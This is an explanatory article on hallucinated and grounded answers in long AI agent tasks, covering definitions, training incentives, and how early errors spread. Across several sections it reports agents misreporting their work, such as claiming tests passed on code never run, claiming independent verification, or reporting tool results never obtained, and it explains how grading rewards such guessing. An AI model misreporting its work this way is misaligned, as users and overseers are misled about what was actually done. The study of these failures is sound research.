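# Grounded and hallucinated solutions in long AI agent tasks

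## What is a hallucinated solution, and what makes an answer grounded?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. It sometimes produces fluent statements that have no basis, such as references to a court case that never took place or a software function that does not exist. Researchers call this hallucination, a term that spread when people mostly used models to answer single questions. Developers have since used the same models to build agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans, acts through tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the results and continues, sometimes for hours, before it returns an answer, a file or a message that the job is done.

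A hallucinated solution is an answer, file or report of success that an agent presents as established although nothing it read, ran or observed supports it. For example, in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for repairing code repositories and reported that the final version produced the required output on both development cases. The program may well have worked, but the agent had no grounds for saying so because the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

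### The agent loop

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), describes the agent's loop as a series of functions. A user sets a goal g. The agent cannot see the true state of its environment (such as a website, file system or database), so at step t it works from a belief state bₜ, its current picture of that environment. It uses the belief state and the goal to form a plan, pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g), then uses the belief state and the plan to choose an action, aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ), usually a tool call. The environment moves to a new state. The agent receives an observation oₜ₊₁, which is a partial view of the new state, records both the action and the observation in memory, updates its belief state to bₜ₊₁ and starts again. At the end it writes a final report. The trajectory is the complete record of plans, actions and observations.

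Each new plan depends on the agent's belief state, not the true state, so a figure in the belief state that no observation supports affects the next action just as a measured figure would. In an invented example, a purchasing manager asks an agent how much the firm will pay one supplier for filter cartridges over the coming year.

1. The agent plans to find the quantity and the unit price. It queries the order database, which returns 400 cartridges a month.
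2. The price stands in a contract in a shared folder. The agent does not open the contract. It writes down $12.50, a figure it recalls from training as typical for such a part.
3. A calculator tool multiplies 400 by 12 by 12.50 and returns $60,000, which is correct.
4. The agent reports that, according to the supplier's contract, the yearly cost is $60,000.

The quantity comes from a database record, and a calculator multiplied it by the price. The price is a fabrication, meaning that nothing in the trajectory supports it, so the total is unsupported too. The words "according to the contract" describe a lookup the agent never made.

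*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions with the environment between its start and its completion, so a four-step task is short. The paper distinguishes horizon from context length and long-term memory, which people often confuse with it. Context length is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session is still available at a later one. All three vary independently. The harness, meaning the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and checks, can help a model with a short context work through a long task by summarising earlier steps, though this risks introducing errors. A model with a very long context may still start every session with no information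 from earlier ones. "Time horizon" is a different measure. It is the length of task, counted in the time a person would need, that an agent completes at a set rate, such as half of its attempts.

In a longer task, the agent might use the $60,000 in a budget, a comparison of suppliers and a recommendation to switch. Everything after step 2 would then depend on a price that nobody looked up.

### Grounding as a relation between claim and evidence

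A claim or action is grounded when evidence that the agent obtained supports it. Grounding is a relation between the claim or action and that evidence, so the same sentence can be supported by one document and not by another.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), from Google Research, gives a workable test. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The paper's example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes because the hearer can do the subtraction, even though no sentence in the paragraph states it. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until someone specifies who and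 when. Hearers may disagree about some statements because they differ in what they know. For example, to accept 558 minutes as the running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy from a list of three running times, a hearer has to add them up and also know that these three films make up the trilogy.

Citing a document implies that it supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), which concerns systems that answer from retrieved documents, formally defines a citation as a link from a statement to a document that supports it. If the document does not support the statement, the citation is a misattribution, as when an answer says "according to the contract" but the contract does not support the claim.

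For an agent, P is everything in the trajectory so far. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in industrial maintenance, defines the evidence set at step t as all the observations from earlier steps, {ω₁, …, ωₜ₋₁}. It classes a step as hallucinated if its reasoning or action includes an entity, value or claim that does not appear in that set or follow from it, or if the step breaks the task specification or oversteps the agent's role. At step 3 of the supplier example, the set contains 400 but not 12.50.

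An agent gets evidence in three forms. Retrieved text, such as a web page or a contract, supports claims about what a source states. The output of a tool or program supports claims about a computation, such as that these tests passed on this version of the code. Observation of the environment, such as the screen after a click or a directory listing, supports claims about the state of the software at that moment. A test log for last hour's version does not support a claim about the current one, and GPT-5.6 Sol made the mistake of relying on such a log.

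Parametric knowledge, what a model can recall from training without looking anything up, is none of these. For *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), researchers gave two Chinese models 3,869 benchmark questions with no retrieval. DeepSeek gave exactly the right answer to 36.65% and Qwen3-32B to 18.58%. The researchers took DeepSeek's score as a sign that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks, so they chose Qwen to write the answers in their search experiments, where they needed to tell evidence from recall. Someone reading an agent's report can't choose the model this way, and can't tell correct recall from a plausible guess by reading the text.

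Having a search tool doesn't guarantee that an agent's answer is grounded, because the agent may search only to confirm what it already recalls. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers removed from a search index every document that supported the right answer, and all the models they tested did worse with that index than with no search. They concluded that the models used search more to confirm their own hypotheses than to discover evidence. But the result would be explained about as well if the models trusted the misleading documents left in the index too readily.

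### Supported is not the same as true

Suppose the supplier's current contract price is $14.20, so the true yearly cost is $68,160. The agent's report can then fall into any of four cells.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The agent opens the current contract, reads $14.20 and reports $68,160. | The folder holds only an outdated, undated copy. The agent reads $13.00 in it and reports $62,400. |
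| Unsupported | The agent recalls $14.20, which happens to match, and reports $68,160. | The agent recalls $12.50 and reports $60,000. |

A test that checks only final answers cannot detect cases in the lower left cell. In one trajectory from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the agent's final report gives the correct title of an essay and claims that the agent independently verified all the constraints in the question. The trajectory does not support this claim. The annotators marked it as an error, but many of the models that the researchers tested as graders found no error, apparently because the answer was right.

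Such cases can be common. *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that operate graphical interfaces, checks separately whether an agent completed the task and whether it saw the evidence that the answer required. Anthropic's Claude gave a passing answer without ever seeing the evidence in 37% of its trajectories on one hard category of task and 29% on another. *EVIDENT* calls this hallucinated success. Google's Gemini saw the evidence but claimed more than the evidence showed in 31% and 29% of its trajectories on the same categories.

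The answer in the upper right cell is grounded, because the agent accurately reported what a bad source said. It would pass under the grading rules in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), because the grader compares the agent's claims with the tool outputs the agent received, not with the world. Rashkin and colleagues likewise left the quality of the source to other measures. A lack of support is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false. The rule "Missing evidence creates uncertainty, not falsity" appears in the instructions for *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a method for estimating how far to trust an agent's claims.

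### Errors against the world and errors against the material

Researchers had named these two standards before agents came into wide use. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source the model received, and factuality as agreement with world knowledge. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a text dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the text.

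Researchers disagree about whether both kinds of error should be called hallucinations. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) include both in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They classify crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone as a factuality hallucination. They classify a summary that moves the source of the Nile to "mountain ranges", when the supplied text put it in the Great Lakes region, as a faithfulness hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object in *HalluLens* that this merges hallucination with a separate problem, factual inaccuracy. Their example is a model whose training data ended in September 2023. When a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. The answer is out of date, since Paris held the Games in 2024, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. Now suppose the model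 is given a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document. "Paris" would then be true but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. They want the two problems kept apart because the remedies differ. Declining to answer prevents hallucinations but adds no knowledge, while retrieval can add it.

Bang and colleagues accept training data as a legitimate source, which suits a chatbot better than an agent. Even if the $12.50 matches prices in the training data, that doesn't justify using it when the agent can open the folder containing the contract.

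Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every use of the word assumes a reference world that fixes what is true, a view of that world available to the model, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Suppose a text puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the text but agrees with reality, so the policy determines whether it is a hallucination. In the supplier task, the reference is the current contract, the view is the set of files the agent can open, and the policy is that the contract overrides memory. Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations, so a lucky recollection of $14.20 would not qualify. Agents warrant a stricter definition, because one that happened to recall the right price this time may well rely on memory for the next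 supplier too.

### Mistakes and lies

An agent can make an error without hallucinating. Liu and colleagues describe an agent on a payment page that has one button to confirm and one to cancel. The agent says it is clicking "Submit", which is a hallucination because the page has no such button. If it had read the page correctly but pressed the wrong button, they would call that an error of planning or of following instructions. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, and defines hallucinated actions as those unfaithful to the instructions, the history or the observations. An agent that reads $14.20 in the contract and then multiplies it incorrectly has also made an ordinary mistake, though Huang and colleagues would classify it as a faithfulness hallucination, under logical inconsistency.

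A false or unsupported statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and means to mislead. An agent's trajectory is seldom enough to establish either condition, and researchers disagree about when an agent's behavior counts as deception. The supplier report could be a lie, but it could equally come from a model whose training rewarded confident answers regardless of uncertainty, which Liu and colleagues classify as an incentive error. We can call the report a hallucinated solution without knowing what caused it.

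### Five places in the loop where things go wrong

Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations by the stage at which they arise. They distinguish five types, with examples such as these:

- Reasoning: a user wants a restaurant suitable for dining with elders, and the agent recommends one that specialises in very spicy crayfish.
- Execution: the agent calls a travel-information tool for Kyoto that does not exist, when the system has a working tool under another name.
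- Perception: a picture shows a chair to the right of a bookshelf, and the agent places it on the left.
- Memorisation: the calendar holds one meeting today and one tomorrow, and the agent lists both for tomorrow.
- Communication: a client's request for a "code review" passes along a chain of agents and arrives as an "old review".

The scheme helps an engineer decide which component to inspect. Its definition, "fictitious or erroneous operations" that stem from overconfidence, is very broad. It covers a picnic plan that was not checked against the user's budget and a misreading caused by a distorted camera lens. Others would call the first an oversight and the second a hardware fault, and the crayfish restaurant looks like what Liu and colleagues call an instruction-following error. Badave and colleagues use a different set of five types (factual, referential, logical, procedural and scope-based)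 and found more than one type in 48.7% of the hallucinated trajectories they studied, so the categories overlap a good deal in practice.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. The supplier report, for example, is an execution hallucination under Lin and colleagues' scheme, because the agent claims a step that it never performed. Badave and colleagues' scheme classifies it as procedural for the same reason, and also as referential, because the contract price it relies on appears nowhere earlier in the trajectory. *trajectory-judge* (2026) counts a right answer reached the wrong way as a failure, so the report fails under that rule whatever the contract says. For *AgentHallu* (2026), researchers label a trajectory hallucinated only when its answer differs from the correct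 one, so the label would depend on whether the contract price was actually $12.50.

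## Why does a model guess when it does not know?

The agent in the supplier task wrote down $12.50 when it could have reported that it had no price. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guesses like this to how developers train and test models. Pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text, leaves the model producing some false statements even if every sentence in that text is true. Post-training, which turns this base model into an assistant, could teach it to answer "I don't know", but most of the prominent tests give no credit for that answer.

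The paper opens with an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give the first author's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

### Generating text and checking text

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A base model gives each statement x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. They then set the model a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in this task come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half come from E at random. A mechanical rule turns the model into a classifier: accept x as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of statements that this rule misjudges, then

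err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

So a model that can't tell valid statements from errors will also generate errors, provided the last two terms are small. The proof comes from looking at how the rule can fail.

- It can accept an error. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors more often than a random draw from E would pick one.
- It can reject a valid statement. Rejected valid statements make up some share of the training text, and a model that imitates the text well gives about that share of its probability to rejected statements overall. The valid ones among them number at most |V|, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for no more than |V|/|E|. The rest of that probability falls on errors.

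The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the task. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and their share of the training text. It is a mild test of calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match real frequencies. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, scaling the probabilities of accepted statements up or down would reduce the training loss, and training should already have made that simple adjustment.

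### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, meaning no rule lets a model work them out from other facts. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with the singleton rate, sr, which can be found by counting. It is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing's estimate of how much of a distribution a sample has missed. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. Then roughly one in five further notices would concern somebody new. A calibrated base model reproduces this pattern. It gives about a fifth of its probability to birthdays it has never seen, and for each such person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The formal result holds with a probability of at least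 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. Kalai and colleagues summarise the bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That is an approximation for large N. In this example, with perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of only about 7.7% for a million training examples and about 18% for 100 million.

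Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this bound, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested that version on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records and varied how often records repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound permits a hallucination rate below the share of one-off facts because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

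Miao and Kearns found the same direction of effect when they fine-tuned language models on biographical text. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40%. The coefficients varied with the model and the data, so the experiments support the direction of the relationship but not a formula for predicting hallucination rates. The journal lists the reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and employers of the two people who proved the theorem.

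### What the bound assumes

The singleton result assumes error-free training data, a single way to write each fact, and questions in use that follow the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. They also assume that the right answers are random and independent across questions. This fits birthdays better than filter cartridge prices, because other suppliers' prices are some evidence of this supplier's price. A guess of $12.50 is likely to be close, but it would still be an error on an invoice.

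Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the earlier version's assumption that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. Because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, that assumption gives a model almost no chance of producing a new true statement. They propose a frontier of candidate statements that are plausible given the data but not settled by it. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws from the frontier can expect one discovery per hallucination. They also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training sets with more one-off facts led to more correct new answers, so one-off facts are associated with useful guesses as well as false ones.

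The earlier version also has an unusual standard of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it counts as a "fact" whatever the source of the training documents can contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. An agent that accurately reports a new price from a contract would also count as hallucinating.

None of these results makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. This is consistent with the bound because the system is badly calibrated as a model of text, so δ is large. Post-training can also worsen a model's calibration. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which the paper reprints, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement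 learning and worse calibration after it. The theorem explains why a base model guesses, but a developer could still train the guessing out of the finished assistant.

### How scoring rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives training because of how developers grade models. Under the usual rule, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A model with confidence c in its best answer has an expected score of c if it gives that answer and 0 if it says "I don't know", so guessing is better whenever c is above zero. Even guessing someone's birthday at random scores 1/365 on average.

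They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, where t is a confidence threshold, with "I don't know" still worth 0. If the model's confidence is c, its expected score for answering is c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t), which is positive only when c is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). At a confidence of 0.6, the model should abstain, because the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. At 0.9, it should answer, because the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

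| Confidence | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score at t = 0.75 | "I don't know" under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

The American SAT used to have such a penalty. It deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.2, so a student who could rule out one of five options gained on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in each question's instructions. Otherwise, an unstated penalty could determine whether a model that guesses more often scores higher than one that abstains more often.

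They also reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Human preferences can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on those preferences inherit the bias. Developers then use these reward models to train the assistant.

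The arithmetic is certain, but it is less clear that it explains how real models behave, because the 2025 paper has no experiment that trains the same model under both rules and compares the results. *Paper close reading*, a forum post from 2026, asks why the leading closed models hallucinate less than they used to while their scores on the same benchmarks keep rising. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both declined to give a date when asked the birthday question. DeepSeek's default model still invented one three times in a row, but it answered that it did not know once the prompt explicitly offered that option. The test covers only one question and a handful of attempts, but it suggests that developers can reduce guessing without waiting for the benchmarks to change, and that the wording of a prompt can matter a good deal.

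The post also questions the focus on uncertainty, because a grader who can't tell a plausible falsehood from the truth will reward the falsehood even when the model could have given a correct answer or an honest refusal.

### From test scores to agents' reports

Graders' mistakes matter more for agents, whose reports are long and take a lot of work to check. Suppose the supplier's contract will not open, and the price the agent recalls has a 10% chance of being right. If a test checks only the total, a confident report scores 0.1 on average, while "I could not open the contract" scores 0. Now suppose the grader is a language model that accepts one wrong report in five. The confident report then scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 on average, and the honest one still scores 0. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that language-model graders may sometimes mark an incorrect bluff as correct.

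Abstaining is provably never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. This also holds for a model with a search tool, so guessing is still the better choice when a search fails. SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks, tests software repair and gives credit only if the submitted patch passes the tests, so an accurate explanation of why the agent could not fix the bug scores the same as a broken patch.

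We can infer what happens when a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning (repeated attempts, with a reward for the successful ones) and the reward follows the same rule. If the grader sometimes accepts reports that only look complete, training will favor them over honest reports of failure. The strength of this incentive depends on how often a guess succeeds, how well the grader checks, and what else the developer rewards. A developer can weaken it by rewarding honest failure reports or deducting points for false ones. An agent that guesses may also act on the guess, and later tool calls or transactions can then amplify the error, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026).

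### Does training in reasoning increase guessing?

Many agents run on reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. Much of that training rewards correct final answers, so if the scoring argument is right, these models should guess more.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer. Some had no known answer, and others left out necessary information, rested on a false premise, depended on a subjective interpretation or were out of date. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which developers train them to reason.

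*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) studies tool hallucination, a failure closer to agent work in which a model might, for example, call a function that does not exist. The paper introduces a diagnostic benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, and compares models as their reasoning improves through reinforcement learning, through distillation (training on another model's outputs) and through switching on a reasoning mode. In all three cases, tool hallucination increased along with task performance. Training on mathematics alone, without tools, had the same effect, so overfitting to tool tasks can't explain the increase. Controlled comparisons tied it more closely to reasoning itself than to reinforcement learning in general.

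That last finding complicates the scoring argument, because switching on a reasoning mode raised the rate without changing any weights or giving any reward. Earlier training may have rewarded guessing in that mode in particular, but a long chain of reasoning may also give a model more opportunity to justify an unsupported answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't, which suggests that missing information is not always the problem.

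Other evidence suggests that reasoning can reduce hallucination. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to models receiving text in fragments, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which reasoning lets them take apart. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. In the forum test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to answer the birthday question with extended reasoning on, but DeepSeek's model still invented a date with reasoning on.

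These results are compatible if reasoning helps when the answer can be worked out and helps much less when a fact is missing. A model cannot reason its way to a stranger's birthday or the price in a contract it has not read. The two 2025 studies predate the current generation of models, so the 24% figure does not measure today's agents.

### The familiar-name circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, for the point at which it commits to answering. They used circuit tracing, which follows how the model's internal features influence one another and the output. Features are patterns of activity that stand for recognisable concepts.

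IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a model that declines unfamiliar questions by default. A circuit that promotes "can't answer" is active unless something suppresses it. When a prompt contains a well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the circuit and the model answers. This can go wrong when the model recognizes a name but lacks the information needed to answer. A blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name can be familiar enough to suppress the circuit even when the model doesn't know the answer.

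This fits the theory of one-off facts quite well. A person may appear in the training text thousands of times while a particular detail about them appears once or not at all, so recognising the name is poor evidence of having learned the detail. The finding also limits the claim that post-training simply rewards guessing, because a model that declines by default has evidently learned to abstain in some cases. Its errors come from a poor signal for when to answer instead.

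The circuit was found in one small model and concerns questions about named entities, so we can't assume it explains every hallucination. It has no obvious connection to miscounted letters, and it doesn't show why an agent would claim to have run a test that it never ran. An agent may well make a similar mistake with a familiar software library, recalling a function that the installed version lacks, but researchers would need to trace this in the models that now run agents. Unlike a chatbot without tools, an agent can also open the library's documentation before it writes the call.

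## How does an early mistake spread through a long task?

An agent that makes a mistake at one step in a hundred can look reliable on short tasks and still fail most long ones. If every step has to succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what came before, the agent completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. Over 100 steps, that is about 37% at 99% accuracy per step and about 90% at 99.9%. If the agent catches and repairs half of its errors, its effective accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises to about 61%.

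Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate s. The number of steps is

H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 steps without an error | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

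Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times longer, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

They offer the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes constant accuracy, independent steps and a model that never corrects itself. Real agents correct some mistakes. A badly worded search wastes one step, and an agent can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes. Errors can also cluster. Suppose an agent makes no errors in nine tasks out of ten, but misunderstands the tenth and gets 10% of its steps wrong. Its average accuracy is still 99%, yet it completes 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time.

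Because later steps depend on earlier ones, one error can lead to others. In propagation, a later step uses an earlier unsupported claim as a premise. The later step may itself be done correctly, as when the calculator in the supplier task multiplied an invented price by the right quantity. An error in the history may also make the model more likely to get new steps wrong.

### Errors that lead to new errors

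Sinha and colleagues looked for this second effect with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

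Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This may be partly because models do worse with more text to attend to. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so length explained part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

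Even three models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, got worse as errors were added. Prompting models to check their own answers did not completely remove the effect. Cutting earlier turns from the history reduced it. The clearest improvement came from having models reason before each answer. Qwen3 models in this "thinking" mode kept a steady accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

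That result shows that thinking models resist making new errors, but not that they repair old ones, because each turn is scored only on the change from the previous total. A model that goes wrong at turn 50 could score perfectly on the next 50 turns while every total it gives is wrong. The task is also artificial and the models date from 2025, although Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks.

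### A wrong value that persists

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested what happens to an earlier error. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, worked through a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag a duplicate instead.

Serval scored these parts separately, which revealed differences that a single success rate would have hidden. In 20 undisturbed runs on each of two machines, the counter was never wrong. Errors in local processing (copying and adding) stayed roughly level. Duplicate recognition got worse. On one machine, the chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The model missed repeats of codes it had last seen 150 or more steps earlier, and increasingly flagged new codes as repeats.

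Serval then changed one past answer, at about step 100, to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model carried the wrong count forward without correcting it. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right value within two steps. The model had instructions to carry the previous count forward, so some persistence of the error is unsurprising. But an agent that reads a figure from its own notes often relies on an earlier value in the same way.

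Adding text to the prompt could also start an error. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, while any effect on local processing was much smaller. Adding a list of codes already seen reduced duplicate errors but broke the counter in every run. Retrieved documents or reminders that developers add at each step may likewise help with one part of a task but disrupt another.

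In a further test of 200 steps, irrelevant text made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when an exact reminder of the count followed the text each time. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. It had no lasting effect in 5 of the 15 runs where Serval could test it, and in 4 others the counter recovered but later failed again. The reminders came from a program that knew the right count, and a deployed agent would need an equally reliable source. The experiment also covers only one small family of models without thinking.

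### One wrong argument in a tool call

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how an early error spreads in agents that used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. Each model attempted the same task twice, once normally and once with a wrong value in its first tool call. The wrong value was plausible and correctly formatted, such as Manchester instead of London. The test harness swapped the value after the model had written the call, so the agent could discover the change only from the result. A program then compared the agent's calls and final answer with the correct tool outputs.

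Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the swap raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Agents had answered 516 of these tasks correctly in the normal runs, but they got 286 of those wrong after the swap. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. Another 39 ended in a refusal, which leaves the task undone but gives the user no false answer.

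The effect was larger in runs where the altered call ran and none of the agent's calls failed validation, with the error rate rising from 26.3% to 71.0%. This comparison is weaker causal evidence because it selects runs by what happened after the swap. It helps explain why the overall effect was smaller, since a wrong argument cannot spread through a call that never runs. Gemini-2.0-Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and its error rate was about 95% with or without the swap, so a test that measured only the change in error rate would have rated it as very robust.

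The grading method mattered almost as much. Three language models graded the same answers using task descriptions that did not contain the correct values. By their majority verdict, the swap raised the error rate by only 2.5 points.

Agents that ran no tool often reported a result anyway. Gurram counted such fabrications for 13 models and found rates from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are minimum estimates, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge identified.

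The harness caused much of this. Models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before making the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model obtained no tool result. Another interface could give a very different rate. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, called tools in 61% of runs here but in 93.5% with its native function-calling format. All 13 models are older than today's leading ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The harness fault could still occur with a newer model, and its effects could spread to any person or agent that relied on the answer.

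### What a summary leaves out

Removing old turns can protect a model from its earlier mistakes, but it can also remove the evidence. Agents on long tasks eventually have to remove something, because the history outgrows the model's context. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual solution, context compaction, in which the agent summarises its history or selects part of it, and sends only this shorter version to the model from then on. An agent may compact its history many times in one session.

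Summaries leave out a larger share of the history as it gets longer. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) measured the summaries that four models wrote as the input grew from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length, so they fell from roughly 48% of the input to about 3%. The researchers could not reliably control this by changing the prompt. A long history contains a lot of repetition, so a summary at 3% of the length may keep much more than 3% of the useful information, but it still has to leave out most of the detail.

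A summary can easily drop the detail that shows where a claim came from. Suppose the purchasing agent's notes read "unit price $12.50, from memory, contract not opened", and the summary keeps only "unit price $12.50". The guessed price now looks like a fact, and a model working from the summary can't tell it from the quantity that came from the database.

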